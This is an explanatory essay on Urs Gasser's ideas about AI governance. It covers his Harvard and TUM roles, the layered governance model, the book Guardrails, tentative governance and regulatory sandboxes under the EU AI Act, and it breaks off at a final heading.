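# Urs Gasser's Ideas on AI Governance and Their Influence on the TUM Think Tank

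## Urs Gasser's path from Harvard to Munich

Urs Gasser is a legal scholar who studies how societies govern new technologies, including artificial intelligence. From 2009 to 2021 he ran the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard University. He then became a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he also heads a school of social sciences and a college of politics. He led the creation of the TUM Think Tank, which began work in 2022. In 2024 he and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger published *Guardrails*, a book about how society should shape the decisions people make.

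The move to Munich changed how Gasser could apply his ideas on AI governance. He went from directing an established centre at Harvard to building new institutions. He also moved from a country with no general AI statute to the European Union, where the European Commission had proposed a binding AI Act a few months before he arrived.

### Governance, hard law and soft law

"Governance" is broader than "government" and covers the ways people in parliaments, standards committees, companies and professional bodies steer conduct in a field. Its binding part is hard law, the statutes and regulations that a court or public authority can enforce. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, is one example. Soft law consists of principles, technical standards and codes of conduct that carry no legal penalty of their own. People follow them because customers,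 colleagues or governments expect it.

The Berkman Klein Center, Gasser's centre at Harvard, reports that its AI team advised the expert group that drafted AI principles for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Forty-two countries adopted the principles, which gave their governments a common vocabulary without a treaty. The principles are soft law, so companies cannot be fined for ignoring them.

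The line between soft law and legislation is blurred, since legislators can write a voluntary standard into a statute. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) puts laws at the top and treats standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification as successive steps in carrying them out. On this view, a standard is more the part of legislation that engineers can use than an alternative to it. Soft law is usually quicker to write and easier to change, which matters a lot when a technology develops fast, but the firms most in need of restraint can decline to follow it.

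### The Berkman Klein Center under Gasser

Gasser came to Harvard Law School in 2002 as a master's student, with two law degrees from Switzerland, and stayed for two years as a research fellow, according to the Berkman Center, as it was then called, when it welcomed him back as executive director. In between, he was a professor at the University of St. Gallen, where he started a research centre for information law. For one long stretch of that time, he travelled to Harvard more than once a month on average. He and John Palfrey, his predecessor as director, wrote *Born Digital* (2008), about the first generation to grow up online. Gasser became executive director in 2009 and a professor of practice at the law school in 2013, according to his TUM staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*.

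The Center studies the law, politics and social effects of digital technology, and its staff also write software, teach and advise. The Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017* includes examples of this work. One team tested whether people in 45 countries could reach well-known websites and found evidence of state filtering in 26 of them. Another ran Lumen, a public database of requests to remove material from the internet. Law students worked on real problems in a legal clinic, and sixteen developers and other technology professionals took a three-week course and then spent twelve weeks building security tools. The Center took its present name that year, after a $15 million gift from Michael Klein, a Harvard Law School graduate. Alex Pascal, executive director since mid-2025, still describes its purpose broadly in *A Letter from Executive Director Alex Pascal*, writing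 of a digital environment that promotes "human agency, dignity, and genuine connection".

It is hard to say from outside how much of this was Gasser's doing. In the Berkman Klein Center's farewell tribute, *Urs Gasser to embark on new role across the Atlantic*, colleagues wrote that the Center "grew significantly" during his tenure, but they gave no staff numbers. The range of projects is easier to see, since the Center's profile page, *Urs Gasser*, connects him with about forty, from cloud computing and student privacy to online hate speech and contact tracing.

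The achievement his colleagues brought up most was an international network of internet and society research centres, which the Center incubated in 2012 and which had over a hundred members by 2021. The network was useful partly because a centre that spotted a new problem in its region would alert the others. Work on harmful speech, for example, produced country reports from India, Brazil and Colombia.

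AI became a main line of work in January 2017, when a group of foundations and wealthy donors put up $27 million for research on AI in the public interest. Harvard Law School announced that the Center and the MIT Media Lab would anchor the effort, which became the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, co-led by Gasser. The first grants gave the two anchors $5.9 million for work on self-driving vehicles, criminal justice and the quality of news and information, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*. In late 2017, the Center and a partner institute in Rio de Janeiro held a symposium on AI and inclusion for the network of centres, with more than 170 participants from over 40 countries.

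In an outside evaluation by the consultancy Caribou Digital, Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022) reviewed over 200 documents, surveyed the grantees and held 30 interviews. They found that the Initiative had paid out about $23 million to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022, including some $14.5 million to the two anchors. The grantees produced more than 250 publications. One grantee in four could link its work to an explicit change in policy or practice, but all such changes in the public sector were at local level in the United States. Only 15% of grantees were based outside the country. Etulain and colleagues concluded that the Initiative could have done more beyond the United States, given its international ambitions.

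These results cover all 39 grantees, and much of the evidence is self-reported, so they are a poor measure of Gasser's personal influence. They do provide some evidence about the method. Research, meetings and advice built up a field and informed a fair number of officials, but seldom led directly to new rules.

### A layered model for AI governance

Gasser's main statement on AI from these years is *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017), a five-page article in the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*. He wrote it with Virgílio Almeida, a Brazilian computer scientist attached to the Center. The article starts from three difficulties. Few people understand how AI systems work, so developers know far more than consumers and policymakers do. People disagree about which uses are desirable, and the disagreements vary from country to country. Even where knowledge and agreement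 exist, the traditional tools of lawmaking are poorly suited to a fast-changing technology. Gasser and Almeida conclude that state commands will not be enough by themselves, and that firms, researchers and civil society must share the work.

Their proposal borrows from engineering. Designers often divide complex systems into modules so that someone can work on one part without thinking about all the others. Engineers describe computer networks, for example, as a stack of layers, with cables and signals at the bottom and the programs people use at the top. Gasser and Almeida arrange AI governance in a similar stack between AI applications and society. The table lists their three layers from the top down, with the instruments as *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) summarises them.

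| Layer | Instruments | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Social and legal | Norms, regulation, legislation | Mid and long term for specific legislation, once applications are mature |
| Ethical | Criteria and principles | Near term for principles |
| Technical | Data governance, algorithm accountability, standards | Near term |

A credit-scoring tool illustrates how the layers cover different tasks. Suppose a bank trains a program on twenty years of loan records to predict which applicants will repay, and the score determines who gets a loan and at what rate.

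The technical layer concerns data and code. If the bank's staff used to turn away applicants from certain districts, the old records will contain few successful borrowers from there, and the program may keep giving residents low scores. Data governance means deciding which records the program may learn from and checking them for this kind of distortion. Algorithm accountability means someone is responsible for the score and an auditor can test it, for instance by comparing how often the program wrongly rejects people from different groups. Gasser and Almeida take up five principles from a 2016 computer science seminar: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness.

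An audit might show that women pay higher rates than men with the same repayment record. The ethical layer addresses whether that is wrong. The article describes an insurer whose software charges a group of people more because of variables such as gender or age, and argues that this violates the principle of equal or fair treatment. The same reasoning applies to the bank even if its score is accurate, because treating someone according to a correct prediction about their group can still be unfair.

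The social and legal layer covers institutions and responsibilities, such as which authority supervises the bank, who pays when the score is wrong, and whether the tool needs a certificate before the bank may use it. As one option, the authors mention legal scholar Matthew Scherer's proposal for a public body with the power to define AI, certify systems and exempt some research from strict liability (liability without proof of fault). They also read the GDPR as giving people a limited right to explanation. The bank would have to tell a rejected applicant what the algorithm is for and what kind of data it uses, but not why it rejected her. Even this limited reading was open to dispute in 2017, and the authors support it with a paper whose title denies that the GDPR contains such a right.

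The time horizons are the most debatable part. In effect, the model starts with soft law and adds binding law later. The argument for this order is that legislators who act early must regulate something they do not yet understand, and may write the wrong rules into law. The objection is that a bank bound only by principles largely polices itself, and the people it misjudges are harmed in the meantime. Gasser and Almeida partly answer this by limiting their sequence to AI-specific legislation and insisting that existing law, above all human rights, applies throughout. Where a country already bans discrimination in lending, the ban also covers the bank's software. But such a ban is hard to enforce when nobody outside the bank can examine the score, which is the information gap the article starts from.

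By June 2023, Gasser was publishing comparisons of an American bill on algorithms with the EU's proposed AI Act, less than six years after he had assigned such legislation to the mid and long term.

Gasser and Almeida call their model a "helpful heuristic", which seems accurate. It sorts instruments and shows that they can support one another. It offers little guidance on who decides when two layers conflict, as when the most accurate score is not the fairest, or on how an organisation would put the layers into daily practice. The later *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* addresses the question of daily practice by splitting the lowest of the three layers into the processes and tools that an organisation needs for each AI system. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites the model loosely, crediting Gasser and Almeida with a "responsibility layer" and a "public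 policy layer", neither of which appears in the 2017 article.

In July 2018 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, circulated *Module on Setting the Stage for AI Governance* (Gasser, Budish and Ashar, 2018), a draft teaching text for policymakers and regulators. Gasser continued to hold two ideas from the layered model, that rules must remain flexible and that different countries' rules must be able to work together.

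### The move to Munich

In 2021 Gasser stepped down at Harvard to take a newly created chair in public policy, governance and innovative technology at TUM. The Berkman Klein Center announced that he would "help build a school of social science and technology". This was an unusual task at a university known for engineering. The TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology opened in October 2021 with Gasser as dean. Its three departments cover governance, educational sciences, and the study of science and technology in society. The School presents its work as part of TUM's commitment to "Human-Centered Engineering".

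Gasser took on a second post at the same time, becoming rector of the Hochschule für Politik München (HfP), in English the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy, on 1 October 2021. The HfP has a separate legal basis. The Bavarian parliament founded it in 1950, at the suggestion of the American occupation authorities, to strengthen the understanding of democracy and the rule of law in the training of civil servants. According to the HfP's history, it moved under TUM's sponsorship in December 2014, and technology then became a central theme of its teaching and research. The rector sets the school's strategic and academic direction, makes financial decisions and hires staff, according to the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy (2024). Its advisory board reappointed Gasser in June 2024.

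The Think Tank developed within the Hochschule für Politik München (HfP). Its managing director, the political scientist Markus Siewert, started in April 2022, and the team moved into its rooms in mid-June. The HfP's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2022*, describes the Think Tank as a platform for exchange with politics, business and society. It names Siewert as the head of the team but doesn't name a founder. TUM's directory of professors says that Gasser "spearheaded" the Think Tank. This isn't independent evidence, since Gasser is a dean at TUM, but it is consistent with the fact that he was rector of the HfP when the Think Tank opened and drew attention to its expansion in his foreword to the 2022 report.

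Members of the TUM school re-elected Gasser dean in 2025, and he spoke as rector at the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy's *HfP Graduation Ceremony 2026* (2026). TUM's web pages from the summer of 2026 still list him as professor, dean and rector. At Harvard, he is still one of the Center's directors and teaches as a visiting law professor. He also chairs an international panel that advises Thailand on AI governance. Earlier, he served on the German government's Digital Council under Angela Merkel and on a commission of AI experts for the president of Colombia.

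The Think Tank opened in June 2022, and *Guardrails* came out in March 2024. The published book therefore cannot have been the plan for the Think Tank's founding, although Gasser may well have brought some of its ideas with him from Harvard.

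## What Guardrails means by a guardrail, and its case against relying on technology

*Guardrails* is about the ways a society influences its members' decisions, which Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger call decision governance. They think debate about digital technology has focused first on who controls the network and then on who holds the data, rather than on decisions. According to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the book's launch at Harvard, they shifted the focus because they believe the real promise of AI is better decisions, and that the more people notice their own failings, the more tempted they are to let a machine decide.

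### What counts as a guardrail

*Guardrails* uses the word "guardrail" for any rule, norm, process, institution or tool through which society shapes an individual's decision without dictating it. The metaphor comes from the barriers along roads and the sides of boats. These barriers show people where the edge is, so they are less likely to step over it by accident, but anyone who really wants to can climb across. The book describes guardrails as being about "marking zones of desirable behavior".

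A speed limit backed by a fine is a guardrail, because a driver rushing someone to hospital can break it and accept the consequences. A chip that stops the car from exceeding the limit is closer to a prison wall, which leaves no such way out. Mayer-Schönberger used the chip as a counter-example in a talk that Janus Boye summarised in 2024, saying that it takes the decision away from the driver.

The difference between a guardrail and a nudge is less clear. In behavioural economics, a nudge presents options in a way that makes people more likely to choose one of them, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Employees can still refuse, but the designer has already decided which option to favour. A guardrail is supposed to mark off a range of acceptable choices. Yet *Guardrails* also describes society "prodding, nudging, or pushing us" towards a particular option,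 and calls these influences guardrails too. It seems to use the word both for social influence in general and for its ideal of what that influence should be.

Since 2023, people in the AI industry have also used "guardrails" to mean the technical filters and restrictions that developers place on an AI system's output. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom the journal *Science* asked to review the book, had expected it to deal partly with these model guardrails, but explains in a blog post that it doesn't. Model guardrails give a chatbot extra context to make false or objectionable text less likely, without guaranteeing success. Bryson sees a similarity between the two kinds of guardrail, since neither is an absolute barrier. However, the book's guardrails act on a person's choice rather than a machine's output. One tool can do both. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing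 a medicine also limits what the chatbot's users can learn before they decide whether to take the medicine.

Informational guardrails affect what people know when they decide. Drug companies, for example, must disclose possible side effects. Decisional guardrails affect how people choose among their options, or how firmly a choice binds them afterwards. EU consumer law, for example, lets most online shoppers cancel a purchase within 14 days. Both examples are laws, but a guardrail can also be a custom, such as declaring conflicts of interest in academic articles, or a practice a company adopts voluntarily.

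### Thick and thin rules

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger also borrow a distinction between thick and thin rules from Lorraine Daston, a historian of science. A thick rule needs interpretation and leaves room for discretion. The Rule of St Benedict, for example, which has governed monasteries since the sixth century, covers meals, work and prayer in great detail but lets the abbot adjust them to circumstances. Benedict invited anyone who disliked his arrangement of the psalms to find a better one.

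A thin rule is a fixed, step-by-step instruction, such as an algorithm. Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, usually consist of thin rules. If a contract promises a passenger compensation when a flight lands three hours late, the program pays at three hours but not at two hours and fifty-nine minutes, whatever the reason for the delay.

People can follow thin rules too, as a clerk does when reading a sum off a tax table. But conventional software can follow only thin rules, so an organisation that hands its decisions to software has to thin out its rules first. *Guardrails* describes a broad shift in this direction and argues for resisting it. It acknowledges that thick rules can also go wrong, because a rule with enough exceptions no longer guides anyone, and recommends self-restraint as the cure.

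### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on technology runs roughly as follows:

1. The future is increasingly uncertain, so nobody can foresee all the situations in which people will have to decide.
2. Good guardrails must therefore adapt to change and keep people's options open.
3. Technical guardrails tend to fix the patterns of the past and to narrow people's options.
4. Society should therefore choose the qualities it wants in its guardrails first, and use technology only where it serves them.

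Fuxreiter (2024), in an early *Book review* of *Guardrails*, links the first three steps by arguing that AI works well only if people are content for things to stay as they have always been, whereas better decisions need more options.

*Guardrails* says that technical guardrails can be effective, and that the principles behind a guardrail matter more than whether it is technical or social. One of its examples is Creative Commons, an organisation that offers standard licences to authors who want to share their work. Since 2002 the licences have come in a machine-readable version, so that software can carry out the choice an author has already made. A search engine can, for example, find photographs that their photographers allow anyone to reuse.

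The second step is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty can be a good reason to give up options in advance. A smoker who is trying to quit, for example, may keep no cigarettes in the house. The fourth step also depends on a separate value judgement, that limits on people's decisions should come from society. Bryson makes this judgement explicit by objecting that companies, and sometimes governments, are encoding limits in digital and inflexible form. The objection to companies doing this would hold even if their software adapted perfectly, because users have no say in how it changes.

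### The Überlingen collision

*Guardrails* opens with an accident that seems to count against its argument. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing freighter were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had automatic collision-avoidance systems that coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends. A Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The systems then issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

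The Boeing's crew obeyed at once, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending, even after a second automated order to climb faster. Learmount, who described the flight recordings for the aviation magazine *FlightGlobal*, writes that the controller's repeated instruction may have reinforced the Tupolev crew's decision. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, 69 of them on the Tupolev, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

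If the crew had followed the machine, those people would almost certainly have lived. Aviation authorities now require pilots to do so. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* instructs them to follow the system even when it contradicts air traffic control. The system can reliably separate two aircraft only if both crews comply, so a pilot who follows personal judgement instead makes it dangerous for the other pilot to obey. The rules were less clear in 2002. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators criticised ambiguities in the international rules, which countries and manufacturers had interpreted differently. The investigators also severely criticised the Swiss air traffic control company for its training and safety management.

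Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger acknowledge that the accident seems to support obeying machines, but they call this "deeply flawed" as a general strategy. They argue that what matters about a guardrail is the kind of decision it makes possible, not whether it is technical or social.

This is reasonable, but it doesn't help a regulator decide when the machine should prevail, and the details of the case are more useful. Both crews wanted the same outcome, they had less than a minute, and each needed to be able to predict what the other would do. A thin rule suits those conditions well. Public authorities also chose this rule knowing what they wanted from it, as the fourth step of the argument recommends. They made an exception too, since the British text does not require pilots to follow an instruction that would jeopardise the aircraft.

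### Misinformation

Public debate has almost none of these features. People disagree about what they want from it, and often about what is true.

The case for automated filtering rests on speed and scale. Fuxreiter cites MIT research in which Twitter users shared false information 70% more often than accurate information. Berkey (2024), in a review of *Guardrails* for a medical journal, writes that Google and Facebook receive millions to billions of removal requests a year, more than any human staff could read. But the companies' software had trouble with social context and changing norms, and Facebook employed 15,000 moderators to make up for it.

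Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's second objection would apply even to an accurate filter. "Letting technology do the work", a phrase DeNoma (2024) highlights in a review of *Guardrails*, could weaken people's own ability to judge whether information is true. Someone who sees only vetted claims gets little practice judging unvetted ones, and may be helpless when the filter misses something new.

Social remedies keep people in practice at checking claims and settling disagreements. On Wikipedia, whose rules are one of the book's case studies, contributors are expected to cite published sources, argue out their disagreements on public pages and reverse one another's changes. They once went to formal mediation over whether to capitalize "the" in "the Beatles". That dispute wasn't urgent, but a false claim that drinking bleach cures an infection needs a quick response, so a filter that acts within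 seconds has a real advantage there.

The worry about lost skills is plausible, but it probably doesn't apply to every filter. Spam filters have hidden most junk email from users for twenty years, and few people would give them up to practise spotting it themselves. Some systems also use software to apply human judgement on a large scale. On the social network X, volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, and an algorithm publishes those rated helpful by users who normally disagree with each other.

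### Mortgage lending

The book's main example of bias is a Black couple in the United States with six-figure salaries and very good credit scores. A lender refused them a mortgage but denied that race was a factor. They eventually got the loan with help from an estate agent and an employer. Guardrails links the case to a 2021 report by the journalists Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner, which found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than White applicants with similar finances (for example, 9 in 100 rather than 5 in 100).

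Martinez and Kirchner, who worked for the news organisation The Markup, analysed more than two million applications for conventional home loans from 2019. Their statistical model held 17 factors constant, including income and debt. They could not include credit scores, because the US government leaves these out of the public data, and the mortgage industry argued that this omission undermined the result. The data also show what lenders decided, but not how far software determined the decision. The study is therefore good evidence of a racial gap in lending, but much weaker evidence that algorithms cause it. Kirkus Reviews (2023) overstates the finding when it describes an algorithm that rejected applicants because they were Black.

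Berkey summarises the explanation in Guardrails as "bias in, bias out", as in the earlier example of the credit-scoring tool. Guardrails adds that once a program's own decisions enter the records, it learns from those as well. An invented example shows how the gap can widen. Suppose a bank has 100 borderline applications from each of two districts, all equally sound, and its staff approve 60 from the first district and 40 from the second. The bank then trains a program to make whichever decision its staff would most likely have made. Of the next 100 such applications from each district, the program approves all from the first and none from the second.

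The bank now retrains the program on both rounds together. The records contain 160 approvals out of 200 for the first district and 40 out of 200 for the second. The gap in approval rates has grown from 20 percentage points to 60, although the applicants were equally good throughout.

Real lenders can avoid this trap by training their models on whether borrowers repaid, but a less obvious version remains. Applicants they refuse never get the chance to repay, so lenders don't find out which refusals were mistakes. They could check by approving a small random sample of the applicants they would otherwise refuse, or audit the results by district. Whether a technical guardrail perpetuates past patterns therefore depends partly on how carefully people design it.

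The example also raises a difficulty for the argument in *Guardrails*. The program learned its bias from people, so returning the decision to people does not remove it. *Owning Decisions* (2024), a philosophical article on automated advice, points out that research has repeatedly found human decisions to be flawed and biased, and that algorithms can potentially improve them. A bank can at least test a program on thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's district, which it can't easily do with a loan officer.

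### AI that can interpret context

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger wrote *Guardrails* before the current generation of AI, and many of their examples involve credit scores, content filters and similar systems. The third step of their argument, the charge of rigidity, fits these systems well but is much weaker against the language models of 2026, which can work with thick rules. A bank can give a model its lending policy, with all the exceptions, and an applicant's letter explaining a year without income, then ask for a reasoned recommendation. Changing the policy may only require rewriting a few paragraphs, whereas retraining thousands of employees takes months.

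The objection that technology narrows the range of decisions has held up better. A hundred loan officers will interpret a thick rule in somewhat different ways, so an applicant rejected by one can try another. If most banks use the same few models, the applicant may get the same answer everywhere.

There is some experimental evidence of this effect in writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write short texts on cultural topics, some with AI suggestions and some without. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards American styles. Everyone was free to reject the suggestions, so they were not a wall by the book's definition, but they still narrowed the participants' choices. However, writing about food or festivals is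 very different from deciding on a loan, and the experiment tested only brief suggestions, which are much simpler than the help today's models offer.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, pose another problem. A guardrail steers a person's decision, and when an agent buys, books or refuses something, there may be no such decision to steer. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the result. In the talk that Boye summarised, Mayer-Schönberger worried that the people approving results would stop questioning the machine and become automatons pressing a button.

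Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, so even trained doctors who were free to ignore the advice missed a good number of the errors. The trial was small, and because it had no group working without AI, it doesn't show whether doctors do better with imperfect advice or with none.

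The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, but a bank employee who approves whatever the model recommends gives applicants little of that protection.

### How reviewers received the book

Most reviewers liked *Guardrails*. Bryson's review in *Science*, *Governing society with flexible AI* (2024), was the most prominent. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes Bryson calling it "short, fascinating, and readable" and praising its clarity about how the parts of governance relate to AI. Jeffrey Mazo, in the journal *Survival*, found it "cleanly argued", in a line that booksellers now print with the 2025 paperback. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so these quotes reveal little about any reservations the reviewers had.

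The Kirkus reviewer was less enthusiastic, saying that the authors had interesting things to say but that the book was dense and complex, and would disappoint readers who wanted a ready-made model of regulation. Berkey, a family doctor, also noted that the authors provide no ultimate answer, but thought their stories made an academic subject accessible. He ended by reassuring fellow doctors that their jobs are secure. That doesn't follow from the book, which is about how people should decide and contains no forecast of which decisions employers will leave to them.

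## Gasser's case for AI rules that can be revised

Rules that guide people's decisions must be open to change if nobody can foresee the situations in which those decisions will be made. In *Guardrails*, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger turn this idea into principles for designing guardrails, and Gasser has since applied much the same reasoning to AI laws. The EU's AI Act is a useful test of this reasoning because lawmakers amended it in July 2026, before its main rules for high-risk systems began to apply.

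### Three design principles

According to *Guardrails*, a good guardrail should empower individuals, be socially anchored and encourage learning. Boye notes that consistency and coherence are not among these principles, although lawyers usually prize both.

Empowering individuals means helping people make better decisions, so that neither a machine nor a group has to check those decisions. Boye recalls Mayer-Schönberger's example of a Korean airliner that crashed because its pilots had forgotten how to land manually. A rule requiring pilots to land manually every few weeks would be an empowering guardrail.

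A guardrail is socially anchored if it comes out of public discussion and people apply it in a social setting. *Guardrails* uses the creation of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, to show how formal and informal guardrails can reinforce each other. Until 1998 the computer scientist Jon Postel managed much of the address system, and other engineers accepted his decisions largely because they trusted him. ICANN then added a board and written bylaws, but it still needed the engineers' cooperation.

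A guardrail should encourage learning by leaving people better prepared for the next decision. Mayer-Schönberger regards transparency as a precondition, since people can't learn from failures they never hear about. If a hospital shares its records of near misses, for example, nurses elsewhere can avoid the same mistakes.

The book introduces these principles with a failure of social guardrails, Robert Falcon Scott's Terra Nova expedition. Roald Amundsen beat Scott to the South Pole by about a month, and Scott and his four companions died on the way back. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger attribute this to bad decisions shaped by social guardrails. A plausible example is the British tradition of hauling sledges by hand, which Scott's party did for most of the journey, while Amundsen used dogs. That custom had strong social anchoring, so social anchoring alone does not make a guardrail good.

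### Self-restraint and irreversible decisions

*Guardrails* warns against thick rules with too many exceptions, and also against rules that ignore context and treat very different cases alike. Its remedy is self-restraint, which means leaving some hard cases to the people who apply the rule and accepting that they will get some of them wrong. The idea is rather loose and also covers keeping a situation from getting out of control.

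Another chapter deals with incomplete information and irreversible decisions. Gans (2024) studied a closely related problem in economics by modelling how quickly a society should adopt AI when it doesn't yet know the harms. In the model, faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, and the case for it is stronger if adoption can be reversed.

A hypothetical example shows why reversibility matters. A government is deciding whether to allow an AI tool for ten years. The tool has a 90% chance of benefiting the country by €10 million a year and a 10% chance of costing it €50 million a year. One year of use is enough to find out which.

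- If the government cannot withdraw its permission, the expected gain is 0.9 × €100 million − 0.1 × €500 million = €40 million.
- If it can withdraw permission after a year, the expected gain is 0.9 × €100 million − 0.1 × €50 million = €85 million.

The power to revise the decision is worth €45 million. But suppose instead that the bad outcome is a single disaster in the first year, costing €5 billion. The expected loss is then €410 million, and the power to withdraw permission afterwards makes no difference. Learning by trial works only when society can survive and correct the first error.

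### Three kinds of AI norm

Gasser applied this thinking to AI in *Governing AI With Intelligence* (2024), an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He compares AI governance to a rainforest, dense with national strategies, ethics principles, technical standards and hundreds of bills. He sorts these norms by what they do:

- Constraining norms limit how people develop or use AI. Some American cities, for example, ban facial recognition.
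- Enabling norms permit or promote AI, for example through subsidies.
- Levelling norms narrow the gap between technology companies and everyone else, for example through disclosure duties or AI lessons in schools.

One product can be subject to all three kinds of norm. In Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an American entrepreneur whose software tailors lessons to each child says he won't enter the European market. The AI Act treats such software as high-risk because it evaluates what pupils have learned and directs their learning. The duties that come with the high-risk label are constraining norms. Letting him test the software under a regulator's supervision would be an enabling norm, and requiring him to tell parents how it assesses their children would be a levelling one. Sorting norms into these three kinds helps identify what a policy lacks, but it can't determine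 how strict the constraints should be.

Gasser draws three lessons for AI governance, on learning, cooperation between different legal systems, and practical skills, but he doesn't expect a universal formula.

### Tentative governance

Gasser sees AI as a strong candidate for tentative governance, in which public and private rule-makers leave room for experiment and can easily update a rule or revoke it once it stops being useful. He favors this approach because the technology changes quickly and there is little evidence about which interventions produce which results. He also wants controlled settings in which rule-makers can lift certain rules to find out what the risks are.

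Gasser's emphasis had changed since the previous year. In *An EU landmark for AI governance* (2023), an editorial for *Science* after the European Parliament voted on the AI Act, he called the Act the most ambitious framework to date and told AI researchers to "brace for impact" well beyond Europe. In the 2024 essay, he still describes it as the most comprehensive AI law, but warns other countries against copying it wholesale. The two positions are compatible, since an ambitious law can also be open to revision, but he is more cautious in the later essay about how much lawmakers know.

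Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger developed the argument in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), an article for *The Regulatory Review*. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Legislators may be making a similar mistake about AI. But waiting until the dangers are clear is also a decision, which Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They consider the choice between acting badly and acting too late a false dilemma, because it assumes that society has only one chance to regulate AI.

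This is a good answer for harms like those of the steam age. Boiler explosions killed people, but engineers could examine the wreckage and legislators could write better rules. Unfair loan refusals can also be examined and the rules improved. But this answer doesn't meet the objection about catastrophe, because changing a rule afterwards can't undo the harm that happened under it. Tentative governance could start with strict rules where a first error might be irreversible, and loosen them as evidence comes in. Neither the essay nor the 2026 article explains when to start that way.

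Flexible rules also make it harder for companies to plan and for citizens to know their rights. At a 2024 panel with Gasser, summarised in TUM Campus Heilbronn's *AI Governance*, Amélie Heldt of the German Chancellery argued for laws that last and leave courts to work out how they apply. Thick rules allow some flexibility without constant revision, because courts can adapt them to new cases. But court cases take years, and judges cannot easily run experiments.

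*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, goes further and argues that the law must not try to keep up with technology at all, partly because of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant for them. This worry is serious because every revision is another chance to lobby. A large company can afford to lobby each time, while a small charity may have spent all its resources on getting the original law passed. Gasser acknowledges in the 2024 essay that established companies influence governance, but he proposes no specific safeguard against it.

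### A regulatory sandbox, step by step

A regulatory sandbox is a legal setting in which a company can test a product without meeting every rule that would otherwise apply. The AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) lists sandboxes, codes of practice and tests in real-world conditions among several provisions for learning. Spain was hosting a pilot in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, according to Covington's *Spotlight Series on Global AI Policy* (2023).

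A hypothetical company with thirty employees wants to sell a program that ranks job applicants. The Act classes such programs as high-risk, so before selling it the company must manage the program's risks, check the training data, keep logs, give employers clear information and make sure that a person can oversee the results.

The company applies to the national authority. The Act gives small businesses priority, and the 2026 amendments extend this to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The company and the authority then agree on a plan that sets out the tests, conditions and time limit.

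The authority relaxes the rules less than Gasser's definition of a sandbox suggests. The company still works towards the Act's requirements and remains liable for any damage it causes to others. Its main protection is that the authority will not fine it for breaching the Act as long as it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. For some projects in the public interest, such as health research, the Act also lets developers reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

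The plan determines what the company measures. Suppose the company runs the program on old applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equivalent qualifications. The program shortlists 300 men and 210 women. The company discovers that the program marks people down for career breaks, and the company corrects this.

Under the plan, the company also tests human oversight by planting errors in 50 rankings. Recruiters who are asked to approve or reject each ranking catch 20 of the errors. Other recruiters, who write their own shortlist before they see the program's, catch 40.

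Unlike the bias test, which improves the product, the oversight test could improve the rule. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and be aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, but it doesn't require them to form their own view first. The authority can put the finding in its annual report to the EU's AI Office. The Commission could then recommend the practice in guidelines, or a standards body could add it to a technical standard, without a new law. The Commission can also amend the list of high-risk uses, within limits, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Changing the human oversight duty itself would require new legislation.

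A single test like this would be weak evidence. Companies volunteer for sandboxes, so those with the most to hide will probably stay away, and recruiters may be more careful when they know a regulator is watching. Results also need to reach other regulators. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explores how the EU could adapt its open-data policies to share them. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, adds that sandboxes risk preferential treatment. The company in the example gets advice from its future supervisor that its competitors do not.

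### The AI Act in late 2026

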